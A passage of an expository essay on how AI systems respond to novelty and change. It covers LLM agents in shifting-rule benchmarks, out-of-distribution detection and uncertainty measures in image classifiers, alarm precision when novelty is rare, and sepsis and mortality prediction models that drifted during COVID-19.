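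The program's lesson may also depend on how many of its changes were harmless. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents only on changes that made a previously successful solution fail. The agents completed computing tasks by typing commands. The researchers found an assumption behind a successful solution, such as that a folder accepts new files, and altered the environment to make it false. They kept a change only if the task could still be solved. On one set of tasks, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0 to 74.5 percent, and the average for seven models fell from 84.1 to 53.4 percent. The agents often saw evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause. Telling them about the change in advance reversed a substantial part of the decline.

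Noticing a change matters much more when the rules change secretly. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models a series of decisions governed by a hidden rule, which the models could investigate with their own test cases. Partway through, the rule changed without warning. A new factor replaced one of the original ones, and another original factor began to favor the opposite decision.

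The models identified between 6 and 64 percent of what had changed, and the four that made the best decisions ranked in the same order on this measure as on decision-making. Among the six models that had learned enough for the change to hurt their performance, scores fell by an average of 26.9 points right after the change and never fully recovered. In 36 percent of the episodes where the comparison was possible, the models described the rule identically before and after the change. Requiring them to run more test cases did not help, which suggests that they chose uninformative ones.

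These results are compatible with SAIL-ON's. An agent can ignore a change if its old behavior is still adequate, but it usually has to notice a change that makes that behavior inadequate. The second kind of change is the kind that calls for caution, and the language models often kept their old beliefs after such changes, which weakens the argument that a changing world keeps an agent cautious.

### More than one change

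Each SAIL-ON trial contained one lasting change, whereas the argument concerns a world that keeps changing in new ways. Kejriwal and Thomas allow a limited exception, in which the number of dice might vary between three and five from game to game. But that number comes from a fixed distribution, which an agent can learn.

The design also affects how a successful agent works. In its published algorithm, OTACON stops checking for changes after its first flag and keeps retraining, which makes sense if only one change is coming. In a home that changed every few months, the system would keep learning, but it would never raise a second flag, and its training data would mix several periods. Holder, Eaves and colleagues leave tests with several types of novelty at once to future work.

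Many newer tests also use a single change. In *EvoBelief* (2026), for example, the key that opens a door changes once, halfway through 40 episodes. An agent that could revise its model of the world solved most episodes both before and after the change.

Psychologists have long used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person must work out a hidden sorting rule that changes several times. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) tested earlier language models on a version of it and told them that the rule would change. They did much worse than people, and their accuracy did not improve with more turns under the same rule. A newer version, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), uses up to eight successive rules and scores how many guesses a model needs to settle on each. This score measures how quickly a model recovers from a rule change, not whether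 it becomes more careful.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested repeated changes in a setting closer to ordinary work. Language-model agents handled 90 turns of scheduling tasks with three groups of tools that did the same job. Only one group was reliable at a time, and which one was reliable could change without notice after turns 15, 40 and 65. An agent could discover a change only from failed calls.

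Two of the four models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, often settled into a routine that didn't call the reliable group. GPT-5.5 completed more tasks, largely by calling several groups in the same turn. This is another way to cope without identifying the change, and it requires extra calls on every turn.

Experience of earlier changes did not clearly help the agents. GPT-5.5 completed 87 percent of tasks when a group that had never worked before became the reliable one at the second change, but 69 percent when this happened at the third. DeepSeek's rate fell from 66 to 44 percent and Gemini's from 39 to 23, while the fourth model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, improved from 60 to 68. Grant and Quiggin argue that people who have often been surprised can infer that more surprises are coming, but three changes were not enough to show that these agents do the same.

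A short instruction had a much larger effect on the two most capable models. Ye told the agents to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. Ye's accuracy score is the probability that calls drawn at random, one from each period after a change, all go to the reliable group. The instruction raised this score from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek, but barely changed it for the other two models.

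## Image classifiers shown objects outside their training

A Monopoly agent can check each move against a written rulebook, but most learned models have no such rulebook. An image classifier is a neural network trained on labeled pictures to sort new ones into a fixed list of categories. If someone shows it an object that fits none of them, any warning has to come from numbers the network itself computes. Researchers have spent about a decade testing whether those numbers can be used to tell such objects from familiar ones.

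### How to compute a novelty signal

The simplest signal that an object is novel is the classifier's low confidence. A network that sorts pictures into airplanes, cats and trucks gives each picture three probabilities that add up to one. A clear picture of a cat might get 0.98 for "cat" and 0.01 for each of the others, while a blurred one might get 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One score is the highest probability, and a low value suggests novelty. Another is the entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is 0.11 for the clear picture and 0.94 for the blurred one. With either score, the network has to divide all the probability among those three categories, even if the picture shows a dog.

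A second signal uses features, the numbers a network computes from a picture just before it assigns probabilities. Pictures of the same category have similar features, so they form a cluster. The usual score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the picture's features are from the center of the nearest cluster, relative to how much the features normally vary. With a single feature whose standard deviation is 2, a picture 6 away from the center has a distance of 3.

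The third signal is the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately from different random starting points. Disagreement is the entropy of the networks' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If one network gives "cat" 100 percent and another gives "truck" 100 percent, the disagreement is 0.69. If both give each label 50 percent, it is zero, because their predictions match even though both rate the picture as ambiguous. Disagreement is the standard estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout, a version that takes less compute, runs a single network many times with random parts switched off.

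Researchers usually compare signals by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that this is the probability that the signal ranks an unfamiliar input above a familiar one. If familiar pictures score 1, 2 and 4 and unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5, the unfamiliar picture ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has an AUROC of 0.5. Like the detection scores in SAIL-ON, AUROC does not measure how well a system reacts.

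### Why an unseen dog can pass for a cat

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it correctly labeled 95 percent of new pictures from these categories. When they showed it dogs, the features it computed almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance, used to detect unfamiliar images, had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A network can separate cats from trucks and airplanes using features that cats share with dogs, and this network's training did not reward it for telling cats and dogs apart. The unknown mushroom posed the same problem, since it was new only in ways that the agent did not measure.

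Li and colleagues estimated how well any formula could separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures. They used four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, to compute features for pictures of both kinds. They then trained a simple classifier, the oracle, to use those features to tell the two groups apart, and tested it on pictures they had held back. A real detector cannot be trained this way, because nobody has examples of the novelty in advance. Even with this advantage, the oracle could not cleanly separate the hardest unfamiliar pictures from the familiar ones.

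The researchers treat the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 as error that no feature-based method can remove. The gap is an estimate of that error, since a more flexible oracle might extract more from the same features. But if a dog and a cat produce identical features, any score computed from those features will be the same for both.

The oracle test also showed that detectors use many irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one set of unfamiliar pictures made detection worse on others, so a designer cannot choose the right combinations without knowing what the unfamiliar pictures will look like.

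There is a mathematical reason for this. Paplhám and colleagues note that the best possible score for an input x is the ratio

p_new(x) / p_familiar(x),

which compares how often x occurs among unfamiliar inputs with how often it occurs among familiar ones. At any given rate of false alarms, no other score catches more unfamiliar inputs. Familiar data can help estimate the denominator, but the numerator requires a description of the novelty, which is exactly what is missing when the novelty is unmodeled.

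When a detector models only familiar data, a better model can be worse at detecting novelty, as Li and colleagues show with a simple example. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers that follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers, used to flag improbable ones, has an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model centered far below zero has an AUROC of 0.92, because it rates larger numbers as less probable and the unfamiliar numbers tend to be larger.

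### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

Another problem with confidence scores is that they measure doubt about which known label is correct, whereas a novelty signal should measure doubt about whether the picture belongs to any known category.

Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a network can reasonably be uncertain which label to choose even though the picture is familiar. When Li and colleagues tested how well confidence scores distinguished only these photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Networks can also be confident about unfamiliar images. A network trained on cars and trucks confidently labeled dogs as trucks, and networks trained on ImageNet were about as confident about striped textures as about familiar photographs.

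One way to detect unfamiliar pictures is to flag those for which a classifier's highest class probability is low. Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar pictures, this method missed 66.5 percent of the unfamiliar pictures when the threshold was set to flag 5 percent of familiar ones. In language, a model that judges how two sentences are related missed at least 95 percent of examples from a dataset based on image captions. These misses may do little harm, because the task was the same and the model may have answered many of the examples correctly.

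A classifier's errors on familiar images also make unfamiliar images harder to distinguish. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examines classifiers whose training data contained wrong labels. Low-confidence cases made up 93 percent of the classifiers' errors on familiar images, and the scores for these errors overlapped with those for unfamiliar images.

### More data, more networks and larger networks

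Ensembles and Bayesian methods are meant to solve this problem by measuring epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues object that these methods measure uncertainty about how to separate the known categories, which shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited familiar data, that uncertainty would disappear, even though unfamiliar objects would still exist. They tested this on a network with a Bayesian last layer that classified images of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the network became worse at detecting unfamiliar objects, until it was little better than an ordinary network with no measure of epistemic uncertainty.

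In this experiment, learning more about familiar things also weakened the response to new ones. This is a serious problem for the idea that new things will make a confident agent uncertain again.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves a related result. For example, suppose a machine has two buttons. Button A gives heads or tails at random, and button B always gives the same side, but nobody knows which. Pressing A a million times leaves an observer just as uncertain about B, while pressing B once removes that uncertainty. More observation removes epistemic uncertainty only if it is of the right thing, which is why the riverboat pilot learned nothing about the sandbar while taking the detour.

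Suppose an ensemble is trained only on button A. In one of the two training regimes Young analyzes, every member learns to predict 50–50 for button B. Their disagreement is therefore zero, although the real epistemic uncertainty is as large as it can be. The average prediction is still uncertain, but the standard calculation counts all of that uncertainty as chance. In the other regime, the members fit a fixed dataset perfectly. Their disagreement then comes from their random starting values, and its size depends on the training settings the designer chose.

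Earlier experiments found that measured uncertainty also shrinks as models grow. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, report that it collapsed in large Bayesian networks and sometimes also when there was little training data. Theory predicts the opposite. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows a similar effect in groups of random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. The more trees each forest contained, the less the forests disagreed.

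Larger models can still be better at detecting novelty, because they learn more varied features. In the study by Li and colleagues, at a 5 percent false alarm rate, the smallest ImageNet network missed 83 percent of the hardest unfamiliar pictures, while the largest, which had learned from internet-scale data, missed 56 percent. But the oracle's error for the largest model was above 5 percentage points, and the best practical method did worse than the oracle. Some improvement also came from models that had already trained on pictures similar to the supposedly unfamiliar ones.

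### What Li and colleagues recommend

Two common remedies give a network examples of unfamiliar things during training. One trains it to be uncertain about them, which improved detection on most tests of new categories but reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered pictures of familiar objects. The other adds a category for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It then recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but often failed with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

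The researchers therefore recommend deciding first whether a system should flag changed inputs or handle them well. If a photograph is noisy or comes from a different camera, a correct answer is usually more useful than a warning. They suggest adding an "anything else" category only if designers can collect representative examples of what the system will receive. They recommend broad pretraining and advise caution with ensembles and Bayesian methods when familiar data are plentiful. In the longer term, they want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different source.

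These recommendations are sensible but, like the robust agents in SAIL-ON, a model that handles a noisy photograph well has no reason to become uncertain about it.

### Tests in which uncertainty rises

Uncertainty often rises when conditions change. In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) tested three object detectors, which locate and label objects in pictures. The detectors had learned from ordinary photographs, and the researchers gave them increasingly unusual images, including paintings, cartoons, sketches and tattoos. The table shows results with Monte Carlo dropout, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

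| Detector | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on tattoos | Rise in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.270 | 0.064 | 97% |
| YOLOv8x | 0.499 | 0.156 | 22% |
| RT-DETRx | 0.449 | 0.137 | 33% |

All three detectors lost more than two thirds of their accuracy, but only Faster R-CNN's entropy nearly doubled, and it was the least accurate of the three on ordinary photographs. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers calculated entropy differently for Faster R-CNN. But even within that detector, entropy did not reliably rise as accuracy fell. It was less accurate on sketches than on handmade objects, yet its entropy was lower on sketches.

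A rise in average uncertainty may also be a poor guide to individual inputs. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, trained a classifier on pictures of clothing and then showed it handwritten Japanese characters. Its average epistemic uncertainty rose almost sixfold, but the AUROC for telling the two kinds of picture apart was only 0.72. A few very high scores can produce this pattern. If nine in ten unfamiliar pictures scored the same as familiar ones and the tenth scored 50 times higher, the average would rise almost sixfold, but the AUROC would be only 0.55.

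Averaging scores over several inputs is more useful when the change affects every input, but it does not help with a single unfamiliar mushroom. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, averaging them over ten pictures at a time would raise an AUROC of 0.72 to about 0.97. OTACON used this approach in the smart home by looking for a lasting shift in its surprise, and hospitals can monitor prediction models in a similar way.

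Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, tested an ensemble of five networks that recognize facial expressions. They altered the test images in eleven ways, such as adding noise or changing the contrast.

| What the ensemble was shown | AUROC of its disagreement |
|---|---|
| Faces with any of eleven alterations, on average | 0.588 |
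| Faces with impulse noise | 0.688 |
| Faces with elastic distortion | 0.504 |
| Pictures that are not faces | 0.754 |
| Faces from another dataset | 0.538 |

Disagreement beat a single network's confidence on nine of the eleven alterations, but the average advantage was only about 0.04. For the five main types of alteration at their most severe, disagreement's average AUROC was 0.699. Inoshita and Ueno consider the low score on the other face dataset desirable, because those faces differ only mildly from the training images. But the ensemble's accuracy was about 71 percent there, compared with 86 percent on its own test set, so its error rate roughly doubled while disagreement gave almost no warning.

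These tests suggest that large, obvious changes are easier to detect than subtle ones, although the striped textures are an exception. Detection also depends on how uncertainty is measured. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, trained classifiers on small pictures from ten categories and tested them on three unfamiliar sets. The standard disagreement measure had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87. A measure that counted only disagreement about the most likely label had 0.70 to 0.83, because it ignored differences in how confident the predictions were. Hofman and colleagues warn that rankings of measures depend on the kind of change.

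### Detecting novelty and avoiding mistakes

A poor novelty detector can still help an agent be cautious, because the agent mainly needs to know when it is likely to be wrong. *MOOD* (2026) tests detectors on models that predict material properties. The detectors' average AUROC was near chance, yet declining to predict on the highest-scoring inputs usually reduced the error. In the study of faces, a single network's confidence was slightly better than ensemble disagreement for avoiding mistakes.

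Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from detecting avoidable errors. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 methods twice, by how well they detected unfamiliar inputs and by how well they found errors a better model would have avoided. On one set of images with about 50 human labels each, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.18 for unfamiliar pictures that resembled the training data and 0.04 for other unfamiliar pictures. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) gives a similar reason for not judging epistemic uncertainty by novelty detection. It uses the term to mean what imprecise labels leave unsettled about the right answer.

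This is a fair defense of the uncertainty methods, but it does not show that novelty makes an agent uncertain. If a method is good at finding errors among familiar inputs but poor at recognizing unfamiliar ones, the agent will be careful in cases it already knows are difficult. The argument holds only if the agent is careful in cases that nobody prepared it for.

Caution based on these signals can also lead a classifier to reject many valid images. To reject 70 percent of altered faces, Inoshita and Ueno's ensemble also had to reject 82 percent of the unaltered faces with ambiguous expressions. Using a single network's confidence would have meant rejecting 90 percent of them.

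### When novelty is rare

AUROC does not depend on how common novelty is, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Let π be the share of inputs that are novel, t the share of novel inputs that a detector catches, and f the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct, called the precision, is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of novel inputs and wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary ones. If 1 input in 1,000 is novel, then 100,000 inputs include 100 novel ones, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary inputs, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are correct. The last column shows the share of correct alarms if the detector caught only 33.5 percent of novel inputs, the average for the highest-probability score in the tests by Li and colleagues.

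| Novel inputs | Correct alarms per 100,000 inputs | False alarms per 100,000 inputs | Precision | Precision if it catches 33.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 6% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% | 43% |

If 1 in 1,000 inputs were novel and the detector caught 90 percent of them, it would have to flag only about 0.09 percent of ordinary inputs for half its alarms to be correct.

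Tests can hide this problem if they contain far more novelty than the world does. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tests one detector on three pools of data. In two pools, where at least 82 percent of items were of the kind it was meant to detect, its average precision was 95.5 percent. In the third, where only 10.5 percent were of that kind, its precision was 18.3 percent, close to the formula's prediction of 17.7 percent.

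*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies the formula to detectors of AI-generated images. An ensemble of detectors raised over nine times as many false alarms as a single detector. As a result, if 1 percent of images were AI-generated, about 13 percent of the ensemble's alarms would be correct, compared with 57 percent of the single detector's.

Surveillance video is an extreme case. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports that anomaly detectors set to catch 90 percent of anomalous frames raised a median of about 31,900 false alarms an hour. An hour of video at ten frames a second has 36,000 frames, so the detectors did about as well as flagging 90 percent of frames at random.

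The table also shows that an agent's caution may depend very little on novelty. An agent that stopped at every alarm would stop about 5,085 times in 100,000 inputs if 1 in 1,000 were novel, and 5,000 times if none were. Nearly all of its caution would come from the alarm threshold its designers chose, so it would be almost as cautious in a world that never changed.

Low precision can still be acceptable if the danger is great enough. When 1 input in 1,000 is novel, the agent makes about 55 needless stops for each novel input it catches, so stopping is worthwhile only if each catch prevents more harm than 55 needless stops cause. If only one novel input in ten is dangerous, the agent makes about 560 needless stops for each danger it catches. Somebody picking wild mushrooms might accept that many needless stops to avoid a deadly one, but few people in other jobs could.

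## Hospital prediction models during COVID-19

COVID-19 was the kind of abrupt, unplanned change that SAIL-ON's evaluators had to invent. A hospital can average even a weak novelty signal over hundreds of patients a day. However, some of the best-documented alarms of the first wave came from a model with no novelty signal.

### More alerts from fewer patients

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical records company Epic Systems, estimates each patient's risk of developing it. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* (2021), the model's score is the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. The university's hospital set its threshold for alerting staff at a score of 6.

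In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. They applied the same threshold at every hospital and allowed at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in the hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
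| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Daily alerts rose by 43 percent while the number of patients fell by 35 percent from three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported that there were too many.

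These alerts signaled a patient's risk, not the model's uncertainty. A high score does not show whether the patient resembles those the model was trained on. The nurses noticed that something had changed.

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. Canceling elective surgery had left hospitals with sicker patients on average, which explains part of the rise. But cancellations can raise only the share of patients with alerts, not the number of alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 daily alerts among 6,634 patients would give a share of 14 percent rather than the observed 21 percent. The additional 410 alerts a day came from patients who scored higher, either because they were at greater risk or because the model overestimated their risk.

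In either case, alarms increased when staff had the least time to respond. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) describes alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to warnings, as a frequent result of false alerts. Nobody measured alarm fatigue in the 24 hospitals, and correct alerts can also overload a ward. But at Michigan, a change in the world led first to more warnings and then to none. Extra alarms do not keep a system cautious if the people responsible for answering them cannot keep up. The same limit applies to remote assistants for robotaxis.

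Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis caught within the following 12 hours.

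Because sepsis is uncommon, most alerts for it are false, just as most alarms about rare novelty are. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospital stays and found that the new version was correct for 14.5 percent of the patients it flagged, but only 4 percent of its individual warnings were correct. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the original version in August 2025.

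### A sepsis model that declines to predict

Another sepsis model, COMPOSER, does have a novelty signal. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, designed it to work in three steps:

1. It condenses the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a set of features.
2. It compares these features with two stored collections of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it.
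3. If the features are too unlike the stored examples, it labels the case indeterminate. Otherwise it calculates a risk score.

The researchers tested COMPOSER on more than 6 million prediction windows from two US health systems. It labeled about 20 percent of the windows without sepsis and 8 percent of those with sepsis as indeterminate. In the intensive care unit of a hospital it had not trained on, it raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is a drop from about six false alarms an hour to fewer than one. COMPOSER also handles missing data differently from the simpler network, so the indeterminate label may not account for the entire drop.

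This flag makes the system issue fewer alerts, whereas COVID-19 made the Epic model issue more. Withholding a score is cautious only if staff keep watching the indeterminate patient closely rather than treating the missing score as good news. The flag then protects the patient from a misleading low score. Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. The danger seems small in their data, since in a typical group of patients, only about 1 percent of those with sepsis were indeterminate in every relevant window. But their test of change over time ended in February 2020, just before the first wave.

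A later system at the same institution, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025), gives some doubtful cases a second check. When COMPOSER's risk score falls in a range where it is unreliable, a language model considers 19 possible diagnoses. The check responds to doubt about which known condition a patient has, and an unfamiliar patient might not trigger it. Two emergency departments used COMPOSER as part of a wider effort to improve care, and its use coincided with a 17 percent relative reduction in deaths from sepsis.

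### Retraining when the patients change

Hospitals can also use a novelty signal to decide when a model needs repair. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, developed a monitor for this purpose with records from 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. The model it monitors predicts whether a patient will die in the hospital within two weeks. The researchers trained the model on data from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020.

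Deaths and diagnoses can take weeks to reach the records, so the monitor doesn't use them. It compares the model's predictions for a reference group of earlier patients with its predictions for patients from the latest 14 days. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = (average similarity within the old group) + (average similarity within the new group) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups).

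Suppose two patients have a similarity of 1 if the model puts both at high risk or both at low risk, and 0 otherwise. If 10 percent of the old group and 20 percent of the new group are at high risk, the average similarity is 0.82 within the old group, 0.68 within the new group and 0.74 between the two. MMD² is then 0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02. It would be zero if both groups had the same share of high-risk patients. The real measure uses finer degrees of similarity, and a statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed.

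The best version of the monitor tested 1,000 hospital stays at a time and declared a shift if the test gave a probability below 1 percent. The model then retrained on the previous 60 days of data, with an updating interval of 120 days. Longer training periods led to overfitting and catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns.

Some of the shifts came from routine changes. At one hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two common blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, and the model became less accurate for several groups of patients. An upgrade to another test, for troponin, caused no detectable shift at two other hospitals. When the researchers analyzed the pandemic period as a whole, they detected no shift. The monitor detected one only in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

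Retraining after a detected shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. Subasri and colleagues report that during the pandemic it raised AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model unchanged. This figure is hard to believe because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance. The original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 across the main groups of diseases. The researchers also appear to have chosen the monitor's settings using the same 18 months of data on which they measured the gain. Retraining probably helped, but by much less than 0.44.

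### Detectable, relevant and harmful changes

A monitor can correctly detect that patients have changed while the model still works well. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital system. The monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the AUROC of the model reading the X-rays stayed about the same. Detection also required large samples. When the researchers artificially increased the share of male patients, the monitor never detected the change in samples of 500 X-rays, but with 4,000 it detected an increase of 40 percent.

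*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three properties of a change. A change is detectable if a statistical test can find it, task-relevant if it affects the model's outputs, and harmful if it worsens some measure of performance. The researchers applied ten kinds of alteration, such as blur, rotation and added noise, to 2,000 chest X-rays at three strengths each. They ran two classifiers on all 30 altered versions of the set, which gave 60 cases. One monitor tracked each classifier's internal features, and another tracked its outputs for five diagnoses.

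The researchers also checked whether the classifiers' calibration had improved or worsened. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 10 percent of the patients with a predicted risk of 10 percent turn out to have the disease.

| Result | Cases out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Feature monitor raised an alarm | 58 |
| Output monitor raised an alarm | 31 |
| Calibration got worse | 38 |
| Calibration improved | 22 |

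At least 27 of the feature monitor's alarms therefore came without an alarm from the output monitor, and at least 20 came when calibration had improved.

An artificial control shows that a detectable change is not always relevant. Each classifier multiplies 1,024 features by fixed weights to produce its outputs, so some changes in the features cancel out. For example, if an output were twice the first feature minus the second, raising the first by 1 and the second by 2 would leave it unchanged. Badea and colleagues made six changes that left every output the same. The feature monitor raised an alarm for all six, and the output monitor raised none.

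The opposite error also occurred in a follow-up with two other networks. The researchers changed the features just enough to push the outputs off target. The feature monitor missed all six changes, including four that clearly made the predictions worse. The output monitor detected those four.

The best monitor depended on the kind of harm. The average movement in the predicted probabilities gave the best estimate of how much their squared error would grow. But a feature monitor best estimated how much worse the classifiers would become at ranking patients by risk, and the average movement in probabilities did worse at this than guessing the average loss. The alterations were artificial, and the two main classifiers fell short of the researchers' own standard for accuracy, so the exact rates may not carry over to hospitals.

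Badea and colleagues recommend checking the scanner or the data when an alarm comes from the features alone. They recommend waiting for changed outputs, confirmed diagnoses or a predefined rule before starting human review, recalibrating the model or returning to an older one. This would spare staff many needless interventions, but waiting for diagnoses leaves patients exposed to more errors if the model has become worse.

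### How models fare over years of use

In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) simulated five years of using such a model at a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. The model estimates each child's chance of admission and adds these up to predict how many beds the hospital will need that day. For example, three children with chances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 count as 1.2 beds.

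Without retraining, the model's average daily error grew from 2.7 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, at a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day from the emergency department. Most of the increase came after January 2022, when COVID-19 cases surged in Western Australia, and the model increasingly predicted too few admissions. With weekly retraining, the error fell from 2.5 beds to 1.8 over the same years. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse, and each retraining would take about five minutes on the hospital's research computers.

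The model that was never retrained still ranked children fairly well by how likely they were to need a bed, with its AUROC falling only from 0.85 to 0.80. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, found a similar pattern in four clinical systems that a large health care organization had used unchanged for 18 to 24 months. Calibration deteriorated first and most consistently, while AUROC often remained stable for months.

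Kopanitsa's calibration figures show that the system that predicts when patients will deteriorate became overconfident rather than uncertain as conditions changed. Its calibration slope fell from 1.01 before deployment to 0.71 after the first six months. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that a model's predictions are too extreme. Taken by itself, a slope of 0.71 means that a predicted risk of 80 percent should be about 73 percent, and one of 20 percent should be about 27 percent.

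Missing and delayed inputs gave earlier warning than outcomes did, and they were more closely linked to poor calibration than were changes in patients' ages or other characteristics. Changes in record-keeping can also affect a model's performance. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) found that switching to a new system of diagnosis codes split a US hospital's records into two distinct periods. Models that predicted deaths generally did better when trained and tested on data from the same period.

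Other models have still performed well years later. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026), a study of Hong Kong hospitals, a model trained on patients from 2008 still had an AUROC of 0.85 in 2018. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) tested a 2016 model of severe tooth loss on survey data from 2024. Its AUROC had barely changed, but only 79 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted.

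*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026), based on Polish intensive care records from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes two kinds of drift. In level drift, the overall risk changes but the relative importance of the risk factors does not, so adjusting the model's baseline is enough. In structural drift, the relative importance of the risk factors changes, and the model needs new weights. Many individual risk factors changed in importance over the decade, but the changes partly canceled out, and the model as a whole showed only level drift. Keeping it accurate was therefore similar to the task of the riverboat pilot, who must keep measuring one changing quantity. A hospital using such a model needs regular new data but has little reason to distrust everything the model has learned.

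### Caution about one patient and repair of the model

COMPOSER flags individual patients at the moment of prediction, so it can hold back a doubtful score before anyone relies on it. The Toronto monitor can only detect a change across a group of patients. At Perth's average of 187 visits a day, collecting 1,000 cases would take more than five days, and patients seen in the meantime would get predictions from the old model. An alarm also doesn't identify which of those predictions were wrong. It gives the hospital a reason to investigate, retrain the model or pause it, but it doesn't make the model itself more cautious with the next patient.

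Retraining can also introduce errors. Kopanitsa warns that a model's alerts can change the outcomes that hospitals later use to judge it. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. A model retrained on those records could give similar patients lower scores.

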